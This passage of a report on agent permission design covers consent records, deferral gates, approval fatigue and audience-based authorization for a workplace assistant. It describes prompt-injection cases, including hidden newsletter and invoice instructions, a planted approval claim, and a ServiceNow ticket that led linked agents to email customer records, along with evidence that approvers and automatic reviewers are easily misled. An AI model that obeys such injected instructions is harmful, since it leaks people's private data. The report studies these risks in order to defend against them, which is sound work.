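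**Standing rules** save effort, but they apply to emails that nobody has written yet. Dana's rule about dates is fairly safe if the program can restrict the post to a month from a fixed list. A rule that covered "news about my leave" could release a diagnosis. Users can also create standing rules almost by accident. In two of the proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed, IsolateGPT and GAAP, each answer from the user becomes a rule for later requests. Wang and colleagues warn that each click on "always allow" widens an agent's permissions and that products have no principled way to narrow them again. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents let users change their rules later, so users can narrow them by hand, but they have to remember to do it.

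A program could also try to predict the person's answer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on people's decisions in a user study. Its predictions were correct 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time among high-confidence predictions. Without any record of a person's earlier choices, accuracy was 66.9%. Ana's program could reasonably skip asking Dana when it predicts a refusal, since a mistake would only block a post. It shouldn't treat a predicted "yes" as consent, because the prediction may be wrong and, even if correct, is not a statement or action by Dana.

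**Approval of a plan** can cover the choice of channel but not the text of the summary. Ana approves the plan before the assistant has read the morning's mail, so nobody can know what the summary will reveal. The plan must also name the channel explicitly. Ji and colleagues' attack on the smart home succeeded because the agent was following its plan correctly but took a value from a message halfway through.

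**Permission through choosing** comes from *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012), which proposes that operating systems infer permission from what people do anyway. For example, clicking a camera button would let an app take one photo without a separate prompt. The button belongs to the operating system, and the app only makes room for it on the screen. The system activates the button only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, and it prevents apps from faking clicks. Similarly, a file picker gives the app the one file the user picks and doesn't let it see the others.

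Roesner and colleagues distinguish permission for one use, for a session, on a schedule, and permanently. For a single use, the system hands over the item immediately, so the app can't save the permission for later. Only 5% of the popular Android apps they examined needed permanent access. Ana's program could offer a list of channels in the same way. After typing "let the team know", she would click #cover, and neither the model nor an email could change her choice.

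The method assumes that the user owns the resource, which is true of her camera but not of Dana's email. If Ana clicks #general, she shows only that she wants to post there, not that Dana agrees. Dana could use a similar control when she writes the email, by picking "all staff" from a list of people who may hear the news. The program could then treat her choice as consent instead of asking her later.

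### Endorsement and declassification

Endorsement and declassification both relax a label, but endorsement changes the trust mark and declassification changes the reader set. Kolluri and colleagues illustrate endorsement with an email that contains a to-do list of ten items, each of which requires a sensitive tool call. Without endorsement, the user has to approve all ten calls. If she endorses the email first, she answers one question and the agent can complete the list. When no sensitive call will follow, the agent can read the data without asking for endorsement.

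Ana may reasonably endorse an email for her own assistant, because she is deciding whose instructions it should follow, but she can't declassify email A. The facilities manager's request to announce the kitchen closure needs both endorsement and declassification. Ana's endorsement confirms that the request is genuine. The manager widens the reader set himself, since he wrote the email and asked for it to reach everyone.

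A mistaken endorsement shows again why a post should have to satisfy both rules. Suppose Ana endorses the newsletter without noticing its hidden instruction to copy Dana's email into #general. The assistant then treats the instruction as trusted. The permitted-flow rule still blocks the post, but if satisfying either rule were enough, the email would appear in #general.

Kolluri and colleagues decided against letting PRUDENTIA ask for declassification. They argue that whether to release private data depends heavily on the situation, and that approving individual calls accounts for this better than a blanket decision. This is a good reason not to let Dana release all of email A with one click, because she can't foresee every post that might draw on it. However, in PRUDENTIA the user approves the call. Dana's consent can combine declassification with per-call approval if it declassifies one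 text, for one audience, in one call.

### A consent record for email A

Suppose Ana settles for a shorter post and Dana agrees to it. The program could store the following record, in which the hash and the channel ID are invented.

```
{
  "grantor": "dana",
  "requested_by": "ana",
  "source": "email A",
  "text": "Dana is away until March. Please contact Ben.",
  "text_sha256": "b41f...09ce",
  "channel": "C01GENERAL",
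  "audience": "all workspace members, no guests",
  "purpose": "tell colleagues whom to contact",
  "granted": "11:20",
  "expires": "17:00",
  "uses": 1,
  "status": "unused"
}
```

The record allows more readers for this text only. Email A keeps its three readers, so the assistant can't use Dana's answer to post her reason for being away. The hash is a short code computed from the text, so if the model later changes the sentence at all, the hashes no longer match and the program has to ask Dana again.

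The program could store the hash without the text, so that people who maintain the records don't learn what Dana agreed to. An ordinary hash would protect such a short sentence poorly, though, because anyone who guessed its form could compute the hash for each of the twelve months and see which one matched. A keyed hash such as HMAC would prevent this as long as the key stays secret.

The audience field covers future employees but excludes guests, so Dana's consent doesn't extend to a contractor who is added to the channel. Software can't verify the purpose from the text, but the purpose field shows Dana and anyone who later reviews the record what she agreed to. In an example from the European Commission, people who consent to the use of their data for a competition have not consented to its use for any other purpose.

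The record also serves as evidence. Article 7 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires a company that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it. A line in the agent's chat history such as "Dana said it was fine" would be weak evidence, because the model may have written it. The program should create the record directly from Dana's answer.

### Asking Dana and waiting for an answer

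Dana may not reply for hours, particularly if her leave has begun. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a gate between an agent and its tools that can handle such delays. For each proposed call a, the gate computes a decision from the call, the current policy P and the state of the system S:

decide(a, P, S) ∈ {permit, defer, deny}.

"Defer" puts the call on hold. When a person approves a deferred call, the approval changes S and the gate decides again, so approval alone doesn't release the call. Fatmi doesn't specify who must approve or how the program should ask, so Ana's company would have to add the rules about grantors. With those rules, the request could go as follows.

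1. **The gate defers the call.** At 09:30 Ana asks for the post in #general. The trusted-action rule holds and the permitted-flow rule fails, but Dana could change that. The program stores the exact call and tells Ana that it is waiting. The assistant can work on something else in the meantime.
2. **The program asks Dana.** It sends her a direct message with the proposed text, the audience, the purpose and the deadline. This message has to satisfy the permitted-flow rule as well. If the text also drew on email B, Dana wouldn't be allowed to see it, so the program would have to split the post and ask Dana and Chen about their own parts.
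3. **Dana answers with a button tied to her account.** An email saying that Dana agrees doesn't count, because an attacker could have written it.
4. **Without an answer by 17:00, the gate denies the call.** Fatmi allows a timeout to end a deferral and makes denial the default whenever the gate can't reach a decision.
5. **If Dana agrees, the gate checks everything again.** It fetches the audience from Slack, compares the hash, and confirms that the record is unused, unexpired and not withdrawn. It also applies the current policy, which may have changed since the morning. Suppose an administrator added two contractors to #general at 11:00. Dana agreed to an audience without guests, so the gate refuses the post even though she said yes at 11:20.
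6. **The program marks the record as used and posts the text.** As with the one-use token, a second attempt fails.

The program could send Ana the same message at 17:00 whether Dana refused or missed the deadline. Ana would then know that she has no permission, but not whether Dana had said no. This would make it a little easier for Dana to refuse a colleague who acts for her employer. The wording of the request also matters, because people often approve things they have not read properly.

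Fatmi's gate also keeps a log of its decisions. Each entry contains a sequence number, hashes of the call and the system state, the policy version, the decision, the time, and a hash of the previous entry. If someone alters or removes an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. The log shows that the gate permitted a post and under which policy, but not whether the message appeared. Ana's program should therefore also store the message ID that Slack returns.

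Faramesh is a company's own design, and Fatmi tested it on a single workstation. When 64 workers submitted the same action a million times, it never ran twice. In 200 tests with a timeout or an emergency stop, the gate always denied or deferred the action. Fatmi reports that coverage, the share of attempts that did not run without a valid permit, was 0.9993 in normal operation. Taken literally, this means about 7 attempts in 10,000 ran without a valid permit, although Fatmi also reports that every deliberate attempt to bypass the gate failed. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to faults and malformed requests that the test program introduced on purpose. None of these tests involved people deciding whether to consent.

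### Withdrawing consent

Article 7(3) of the regulation, which the data protection firm DATUREX GmbH reproduces on its website, lets people withdraw consent at any time and requires withdrawing to be as easy as consenting. The message that asked Dana for permission could therefore keep a "withdraw" button after she agrees. Commercial agents let users change their rules in settings, but these wouldn't help Dana because they belong to Ana.

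If she withdraws consent before the post, the program changes the record's status and the final check fails. The check and the change to "used" must happen as a single step, because otherwise her withdrawal could arrive between them and have no effect.

Withdrawing consent has much less effect after the message is posted. Under Article 7(3), the earlier use of the data remains lawful. Fatmi's gate likewise lets an operator revoke a permit to prevent further use, but this doesn't undo a call that has already run. Ana's program could delete the message from #general and refuse any request to repeat it, but it couldn't recall a screenshot or make colleagues forget what they had read. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* points out that other recipients may already have stored the data and that another agent may continue as though the consent were still in force. The request should therefore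 tell Dana, before she agrees, that withdrawal can remove the message but can't take back what people have learned from it.

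## Making approval prompts people can judge

Dana's consent means little if she taps "Allow" without reading the question. Even if the gate holds the post, records her answer and matches the hash correctly, her medical news will still appear in #general. Her answer is more likely to reflect what she wants if the program interrupts her rarely and each prompt shows what the post would reveal and to whom.

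### Why people stop reading prompts

People who repeatedly see the same kind of warning tend to stop reading it. This habituation affected phone users long before AI agents. Android used to list an app's permissions just before installation, and users could accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports on a survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25 others. About 17% of each group looked at the permissions when they installed an app, and only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what permissions allowed. In the laboratory, ten people knew about the list but ignored it, and three of them said they used to read it. About 90% of apps triggered a warning, so a warning revealed little about a particular app.

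The wording made matters worse because Android named resources, such as "full Internet access", and left users to work out what an app might do with them. It also listed the permission to place phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money". Of the people asked about this permission, 30 knew that it allowed calls, but 27 thought it let the app charge their credit card. Felt and colleagues recommended describing risks instead of resources and hiding warnings about permissions that could do little harm.

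Agents can ask for approval much more often than a phone does. Wang and colleagues note that a single request to reorganise code can trigger dozens of prompts. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, accept 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they evidently read some requests. They may also object to plans more often because they have opinions about how to do the work.

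If 97% of commands are safe, someone who reads every prompt closely will still approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran a test in which the right answer was known. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, though tiredness may explain part of the fall.

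Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with its own automatic classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working on a practice project and had less to lose than Dana. But the direction of the result is plausible, and a competitor reports the same problem. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, write that users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, approve commands without fully understanding them because they are tired or lack expertise. The article gives no approval rate for people, and its 99% figure is the rate at which an automatic reviewer approves requests.

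Too many prompts can also lead people to switch them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

A company that relies on approval should therefore check whether its staff are making real decisions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes a standard way for banks to document the controls that contain an agent. Under this proposal, a bank can't claim that a person controls an agent if the approval logs show that people accept requests reflexively. Ana's company could look for answers that arrive faster than anyone could read the text.

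### Asking less often

Many agents ask for approval before every consequential call because they can't determine which calls are safe. An agent with labels can ask for approval only when a call breaks its policy. Kolluri and colleagues measured the reduction in approval requests with two metrics. For a run τ of a task, let v(τ) be the number of calls that need a person's approval.

- **Human-in-the-loop load** is the sum of v(τ) over all the tasks that the agent completes.
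- **Task completion rate at k**, or TCR@k, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v(τ) ≤ k.

Suppose Ana's assistant attempts four tasks. It completes three of them, with 0, 1 and 3 approvals, and fails the fourth. Its load is 4, its TCR@0 is 25%, its TCR@1 is 50%, and its TCR@3 is 75%. The load leaves out failed tasks because a person would probably stop an agent that kept proposing forbidden calls without making progress.

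Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. The basic agent has no labels and asks before every consequential call. The second agent adds labels and asks only when a call breaks the policy. FIDES also hides untrusted data in variables, and PRUDENTIA plans around the policies as well. The results below are averages over five repeats with OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Agent | Load | Tasks completed without approval (TCR@0) | Tasks completed with any number of approvals |
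|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.2 | 24.3% | 62.5% |
| Basic with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% | 62.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% | 64.3% |
| PRUDENTIA | 16.4 | 59.1% | 69.8% |

Labels alone cut approval requests by about a third without reducing the number of completed tasks. Over AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, the basic agent needed about eight approvals for every ten tasks it completed, and PRUDENTIA needed between two and three. The difference in approvals between FIDES and PRUDENTIA is small compared with the variation between repeats, so PRUDENTIA's main advantage with this model is that it completes more tasks without help.

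That advantage depends on the model. With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA reduced the load from FIDES's 41.3 to 7.3 and completed 72.7% of tasks without approval. With GPT-4o, it did worse than FIDES on both measures, with a load of 23.8 against 7.8 and 42.5% of tasks completed without approval against 50.3%. Kolluri and colleagues argue that models trained to reason step by step, which GPT-4o was not, handle variables and policies better. PRUDENTIA also cost more to run, at about 4.7 cents per task on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 0.5 cents for the basic agent with labels. The researchers had not tried to reduce the cost.

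Some tasks need no approval because the agent can do them without reading untrusted text. On WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated websites, the user asks for a comment or an upvote. PRUDENTIA never needed approval for these tasks, while the basic agent needed between 1 and 3.65 approvals per task on average, depending on the model and website. Posting an office closure notice that Ana dictates is a similar task.

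Ana's company should expect more questions than these figures suggest, because its program requires a post to satisfy both the permitted-flow rule and the trusted-action rule, not just one. Kolluri and colleagues also point out that labels can replace only the approvals that exist for security. If the assistant writes the wrong month in a post to #cover, the post still satisfies both rules, so it goes out without anyone getting a chance to correct it.

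The experiment counted approval prompts but didn't show them to anyone. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would approve the calls needed for ordinary tasks and stop those that came from an attack. Anthropic's study makes the second assumption look optimistic. Fewer prompts should still help, because people seem to catch more when they have seen fewer, but the experiment can't show how much.

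Another way to reduce prompts is to let a second model answer them. Trębacz and colleagues describe a sample of 10,000 actions by Codex, of which 720 reached beyond the restricted area where it may act freely and would have interrupted the user in manual mode. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and denied 7, and Codex stopped to ask the user in only 3 cases. But testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such a system to give firm guarantees. In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

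Like a model that predicts people's answers, such a reviewer could reject requests on Dana's behalf but not consent for her.

### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

A person can read a prompt carefully and still approve a leak if the prompt leaves out the reason to refuse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains a hidden instruction, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but the prompt doesn't show that the agent copied raw rows into the file in an earlier step.

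Ana's assistant might copy Dana's email into a file called `rota.txt` and an hour later ask to post `rota.txt` in #general. Ana could easily mistake the file for a harmless rota.

Hossain and colleagues' solution is the Cumulative Consent Ledger (CCL). Its monitor records the calls the agent makes and ignores the agent's description of them. It also keeps a graph of where each file came from. As with FIDES's labels, a file inherits the sources of everything the agent read to write it. But the graph also preserves the steps in between, so the program can show a person how the email got into the post.

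Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's original restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". "Unknown" means that the record is incomplete. The approval screen doesn't show this verdict. It follows four principles:

1. It quotes the user's restriction word for word.
2. It shows the exact tool, file and recipient.
3. It describes the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps in one statement.
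4. It links that statement to the recorded events, so that the reader can check it.

For the invoices, the user reads in the statement that the attachment contains data from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor, then decides whether this is acceptable.

Hossain and colleagues tested the screen with 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions in total. The conventional prompt showed only a short description of the action. A second interface added the exact details of the call, and the chronological log added the user's restriction and the full history. CCL presented the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence.

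| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| CCL | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The log reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points compared with the conventional prompt, and CCL, which organises the same facts around the consequence, reduced them by another 8.3 points. After adjusting for differences such as task type and workflow length, CCL's further reduction was 7.9 points. Its 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true effect, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. CCL may therefore be no better than the log at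 preventing unsafe approvals, although people decided about five seconds faster with it.

With CCL, however, people took twice as long as with the conventional prompt, reported a heavier workload and refused slightly more of the safe requests. CCL didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with CCL and the same number with the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence can't explain such a chain and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account.

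The volunteers were unpaid and recruited through social media, and Hossain and colleagues didn't register their analysis in advance. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had reason to stay alert. Even with the conventional prompt, they refused 45% of unsafe requests, whereas Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The two studies used different tasks, but Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous prompt while working on a coding task, which is closer to what happens at work, so CCL's 24.2% is probably too low an estimate for an ordinary office.

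The study also assumed that the monitor had found the right consequence. Hossain and colleagues tested that assumption separately on 120 scripted violations. The monitor detected 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. On 120 matching safe cases, it raised 5 false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. Automatically blocking violations and unknowns reduced unsafe actions from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs with one small open model, and from 58 to 7 with another. But each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

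These results depend on a good record. Of the 80 violations that required looking back at earlier steps, the monitor detected 69 with the full system, 48 without the links between files, and 51 when some events were missing from the log. When the log was incomplete, blocking every unknown case reduced the share of harmless runs that finished to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person with a note of the missing evidence. That could work if the program can't determine which of two emails a sentence came from. It makes less sense if the program can't determine who reads the channel, because Dana can't meaningfully agree to share an email with an unknown audience.

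### A poor prompt and a good one

Ana has asked her assistant to post email A in #general, and the program needs Dana's answer. A poor prompt might look like this:

```
Ana's assistant wants to use send_message in #general.

[Allow]   [Always allow]   [Deny]
```

Dana can't tell from this that the message is her own email. She might assume it's a routine announcement and click "Always allow" to avoid further questions.

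A better prompt would show her what the post reveals and to whom. The wording of the email here is invented.

```
1  Ana wants to post one of your emails in #general.
2  You sent it to:     Ana and Ben, today at 08:12   [open email]
3  Text of the post:   "I'm having an operation in January and
                        will be on medical leave until March."
4  Who could read it:  all 120 people in the workspace, and anyone
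                        who joins later
5  What would change:  117 people who didn't receive your email
                        could read this text.
6  Ana's reason:       "So people know why you're away."
7  If you refuse or don't answer by 17:00, the assistant won't post
   it. Ana and Ben will arrange cover either way.
8  If you agree, you can have the message deleted later, but some
   people may already have read it.
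```

   [Don't post]   [Suggest other wording]   [Post this text once]
```

- **Line 1** names the person who asked. Dana may trust Ana, but she should know that this is Ana's wish and not a company requirement.
- **Line 2** reminds Dana of the readers she chose. It does the work of the quoted restriction in CCL, since Dana never wrote "don't share this", and the link lets her check the source. If the text had passed through `rota.txt`, this line should also show that step.
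- **Line 3** contains the whole text, because "a summary of your email" would leave Dana to guess whether it mentioned the operation.
- **Line 4** describes the audience in people. Dana may know what #general is, but a channel's name doesn't show how many people can read it, and she might not think of future employees.
- **Line 5** states the consequence. The program can calculate the number by removing the email's readers from the channel's audience, so no language model has to write this line. A model could produce something more vivid, such as "Everyone will learn about your operation", but it could also get the consequence wrong or follow an instruction hidden in an email.
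- **Line 6** gives the purpose in Ana's own words. She should enter it in a separate field and know that Dana will see it.
- **Line 7** explains what happens if Dana refuses or doesn't answer. The program should promise that cover won't depend on her answer only if the company has agreed to this.
- **Line 8** tells her, before she decides, what deletion can't undo.

Each button is labeled with what it does, which is clearer than "Allow" and "Deny". None creates a permanent rule. "Suggest other wording" lets Dana propose "Dana is away until March" instead of having to approve or block her whole email. Ana would have to accept the new text too, because the post appears in her name.

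The program should fill in every line except line 3 using its own records. Kolluri and colleagues warn that an attacker could try to manipulate what the approver sees, and they suggest using labels and the origin of the data to prevent this. Line 3 has to show the proposed text, which might include a planted sentence such as "HR has already approved this post". A frame around the text would help Dana recognise that the sentence is part of the post and doesn't come from the program. The program must carry out exactly the action that the person approved.

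This prompt applies Hossain and colleagues' four principles and Felt and colleagues' advice about stating risks, but it is untested. It is also eight lines long, and Dana might skip most of it if she received several a day. The program could put lines 3 and 5 at the top, since they matter most to her decision.

### How many leaks to expect

Suppose the assistants at Ana's company make 200 posts a day. The program allows 190 of them (95%) under the two rules and sends the other 10 to someone for approval. Two of those 10 are unsafe, meaning the person would refuse them if they understood the consequences. If the 190 allowed posts are harmless, the expected number of daily leaks is twice the share of unsafe requests that people approve. The table uses the rates from Hossain and colleagues' study.

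| Interface | Leaks per day | Leaks in 20 working days | Safe posts refused per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 2 × 0.550 = 1.10 | 22.0 | 0.67 |
| Exact details | 2 × 0.433 = 0.87 | 17.3 | 0.80 |
| Chronological log | 2 × 0.325 = 0.65 | 13.0 | 1.00 |
| CCL | 2 × 0.242 = 0.48 | 9.7 | 1.13 |

With CCL, the company would still leak something private about every other day. Compared with the conventional prompt, it would avoid about 12 leaks in 20 working days but refuse about 9 more harmless posts. That is worthwhile if the leaks resemble Dana's email, because a colleague whose harmless post is refused can ask again. The gain over the log is less certain. Applied to 40 unsafe requests, the study's interval runs from about eight fewer leaks with CCL to one or two more.

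Real rates could be worse because only a fifth of these requests are unsafe, compared with half in the study. If people refused 13.6% of the unsafe requests, as Anthropic's testers did, the company would expect about 1.7 leaks a day.

Suppose instead that the company had no labels and asked one administrator to review all 200 posts. The same two unsafe requests would be mixed in with 198 safe ones. If the administrator refused 5% of requests, the rate Anthropic observed after 50 or more prompts, an average of about 1.9 unsafe posts would still get through each day, so the review would prevent almost none of them.

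Sending each request to the owner of the data spreads the work. Ten requests a day among 120 people is an average of one per person every 12 working days, which gives people little chance to start approving by habit. But the requests won't be evenly spread. If many assistants summarise one manager's emails, that manager could receive several requests each morning, and the company should watch that manager's answers most closely.

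The company can also reduce the number of unsafe requests that people have to judge. If one of the two unsafe requests each day involves health information, and the employer has banned such information from #general, the program can deny that post without asking. This halves expected leaks with every interface, from 0.48 to 0.24 a day with CCL.

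## Shared agents, linked agents and memory

The checks described so far assume that only Ana gives the assistant requests, that it does all the work itself, and that it starts each task with no memory of earlier ones. But many workplace agents answer anyone in a channel, hand work to other agents and keep notes for months. Dana's news can then reach #general even though software correctly confirmed earlier that Ana may read email A.

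### One person's access, many readers

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent works with the officer's permissions, which include access to salary data, so its answers can reveal confidential salaries to channel members who aren't allowed to see them.

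*When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) retells the story with a junior analyst who asks about the third-quarter compensation budget. The agent retrieves executive salary schedules along with the budget, and everyone in the channel learns what the chief executive earns. Kolhe attributes this version to the OpenID Foundation, but South's example of the finance chief doesn't include the analyst.

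Nobody attacks the agent in either version, and every access check succeeds. OAuth lets an app use some of one person's permissions, and Kolhe argues that this worked because apps returned the data to the person who had authorised access. South writes that agents have no standard way to limit themselves to the permissions that everyone in a channel shares. If Ana connected her mailbox to an assistant in #general, Chen could ask "Who's away next month?" and the assistant might answer from email A in front of 120 people.

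Kolhe's remedy is authorization by audience, which lets the agent use only what everyone who will see the answer may read. Let D(p) be the set of items that person p may read. For an answer in channel c, the agent may use only the items in

U(c) = ⋂ D(p), taken over every person p in Aud(c).

An item is in D(p) exactly when p is in its reader set, R(item). The item is therefore in U(c) exactly when Aud(c) ⊆ R(item). This is the permitted-flow rule, applied before the agent retrieves anything. The table applies the rule to three emails in Ana's mailbox, including the complaint that Chen sent only to her.

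| Where someone asks | Audience | Email A | Email B | Chen's complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's direct message to the assistant | {Ana} | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| #cover | {Ana, Ben} | Yes | Yes | No |
| #cover after Chen joins | {Ana, Ben, Chen} | No | Yes | No |
| #general | All 120 members | No | No | No |

If the program checks permissions before retrieval, no later filter has to recognise a salary or a diagnosis in the agent's answer. The program has to check again before posting, because someone could join the channel in the meantime. The method also needs accurate permission records for every system the agent reads. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity and authorization software, and doesn't report a test of the design.

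The drawback is that one new member can make the assistant less useful to everyone else, as Chen does in #cover. The assistant could instead prepare a separate answer for each person. *Harness-MU* (2026) gives a planning model a list of who may see a resource, and the plan specifies whether a second model should share it with each user or politely refuse and offer other help. The refusal must not name the people who have access. If Chen asked about Dana, "Only Ana and Ben can see that" would reveal that there is something to see.

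Separate answers have to go out as private messages, because everyone in a channel can read a reply to one member. The ban on sharing in Harness-MU's planning step is also a prompt instruction, so the program would still need to check each message. Models seem to follow instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tested whether models follow explicit rules about what each user may learn, and *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) reports that the violations increased over several turns.

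### Claude Tag

Claude Tag puts Anthropic's model, Claude, in Slack channels as a shared assistant. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (June 2026) argues that when several people direct the same agent, no one person's permissions are always the right ones. Claude therefore has its own account in each system. An administrator groups credentials into bundles and attaches them to all of Slack, to a workspace or to one channel. Everyone in a channel gets the same access through Claude.

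Claude works in an isolated environment that contains none of these credentials. Its outbound requests pass through a proxy. According to Anthropic's June documentation, the proxy attached a credential if a rule called for one, forwarded the request without one if the administrator had only allowed the destination, and blocked everything else. The default has since become a little looser. Anthropic says a new setup can reach a list of software download sites, and web searches run on Anthropic's servers, outside the proxy's rules.

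One-to-one direct messages run on the user's own Claude account, with their connections to email and other services. Group direct messages use Claude's own accounts, as channels do.

Under this design, Chen can't reach Ana's mailbox by asking Claude in #general, because the channel has no credential for it. An injected instruction can't make code in the isolated environment send Dana's email to an unapproved server. But the proxy only controls which systems Claude can reach, and doesn't check whether the people who will read a reply are allowed to see the information in it. Anthropic acknowledges that a member who can't open a code repository can get Claude to read it if the channel's settings give Claude access.

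Suppose an administrator gives the public channel #office-move a bundle that can open the detailed leave records, which only Ana and Ben may read. Any member, or anyone else at the company who joined, could then ask Claude when Dana will be back and why she is away. Anthropic warns that the rules for joining a public channel become the real access control for its bundles, and advises keeping powerful credentials in private channels. A bundle is safe in channel c only if Aud(c) ⊆ R(x) for every item x that it can open. A bundle that opens only the leave records would pass this test in #cover until someone other than Ana and Ben joined.

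Anthropic advises giving a channel only the access that its least privileged member has. This has much the same effect, but an administrator has to set it up by hand. Administrators can also attach bundles to every channel whose name fits a pattern, and then anyone who can rename a channel can change what Claude is allowed to access there.

By default, Claude Tag stops answering in a channel that includes a guest. A company can instead choose a mode in which Claude loses the access it inherited from the workspace while a guest is present. Anthropic says a conversation already under way starts over with the reduced access when a member next writes in it. Claude also stops searching the workspace, because the results could include messages that the guest can't see. This is a coarse way to match Claude's access to its audience, but the documentation describes no similar restart when an ordinary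 colleague joins.

In July, Anthropic wrote that personal connections never applied in channels, but its current documentation allows them. *Claude Tag*, a page of personal notes about the product, dates the change to September 2026. Ana can now make a request in #general that requires her mailbox. Claude asks for her approval in a prompt only she can see, then reads her mail with her permissions. Requests from other people can't use her connection.

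Ana can choose to review every result before it appears in the channel, or only the results that an automatic check flags as sensitive. The check looks for medical information, so it would probably hold a summary of email A, but it could easily pass Chen's list of free weeks. Anthropic calls the check a screen, not a guarantee, and warns that it does not test whether others in the channel have the same access as the person asking. The permitted-flow rule would test this. Dana has no say in the review because Ana is the reviewer.

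In June, Anthropic wrote that a shared channel could never become a "side door" into private documents, because it involved no personal credentials. That reason no longer applies to tasks that use someone's own connections. Anthropic plans a check that would let Claude act only if both the channel's settings and the requester's permissions allow it. This would stop Chen from using the leave records in #office-move. But if Ana asked there, the check would allow it, and everyone in the channel could read the answer.

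### The Agent Access Model

In August 2026, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare proposed tying an agent's access to a task instead of a channel. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock starts with a template that lists what a type of task may do. When a task begins, the program keeps only the permissions shared by the template, the person and the agent service, then applies the resource owners' policies. The agent can't exceed the resulting permissions during the task.

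A mechanism called the Trust Ratchet then removes permissions when the agent reads protected data. In Silverlock's example, a finance agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers. The program holds the report back until every enforcement point confirms that it has closed the paths to the processor and its support desk. One ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the account history to a support case. The agent's call to do so fails, although the original task allowed it. The agent can still post to the finance channel, but only a fixed form with a status and numerical totals.

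For Ana, the ratchet could block posts to #general before the model receives email A and still allow posts to #cover. For the rest of the task, it would also stop an office closure notice from going to #general, even if she dictated it. FIDES could still post that notice if it had kept the emails in variables. The ratchet's advantage is that it doesn't need to track which email influenced which sentence. Nobody can lift the restriction during the task. A new task starts with fresh permissions, but protected data may enter it only with an equally strict classification, unless someone with the authority has declassified the data.

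The model assumes that one authority, fixed in advance, governs the whole task. Silverlock describes shared agents as an unsolved problem and gives the example of Alice, who may see revenue data, and Bob, who may not. If an agent such as Claude summarises a thread using Alice's data and Bob then asks about it, the agent can either leak the data or refuse and become less useful. A company can isolate each person's work or limit the agent to the permissions its users share, but both options have significant drawbacks.

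Saved answers can also bypass a check on the mailbox. If the assistant stores its reply to Ana's "Who's covering next month?" and returns it when Chen asks the same question, no program reads email A again, so the check never runs. Silverlock suggests labelling each retrieved item and stored answer, then comparing the labels with the permissions of the person asking, once before the data enters the context and again before the assistant sends the answer. In a channel, that comparison should cover everyone who can read the answer, not just the person asking.

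### One agent reads and another posts

Heute's account of the Grok Bot leak, which involved two linked bots, suggests that labels are still needed when work is split between agents. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes a deliberate test on ServiceNow, a platform for support requests and other office work. Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni added a line to a support ticket telling any AI agent to email him sensitive data from someone else's ticket. The agent that read the ticket recruited other agents that could read customer records and send email, and together they carried out the request.

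ServiceNow replied that the system was working as designed. It updated its documentation and warned customers, but left the feature on by default. Costello thinks the only fix is to involve a person. Labels offer another fix, because the email tool could have refused to send the records to an address outside the records' reader set.

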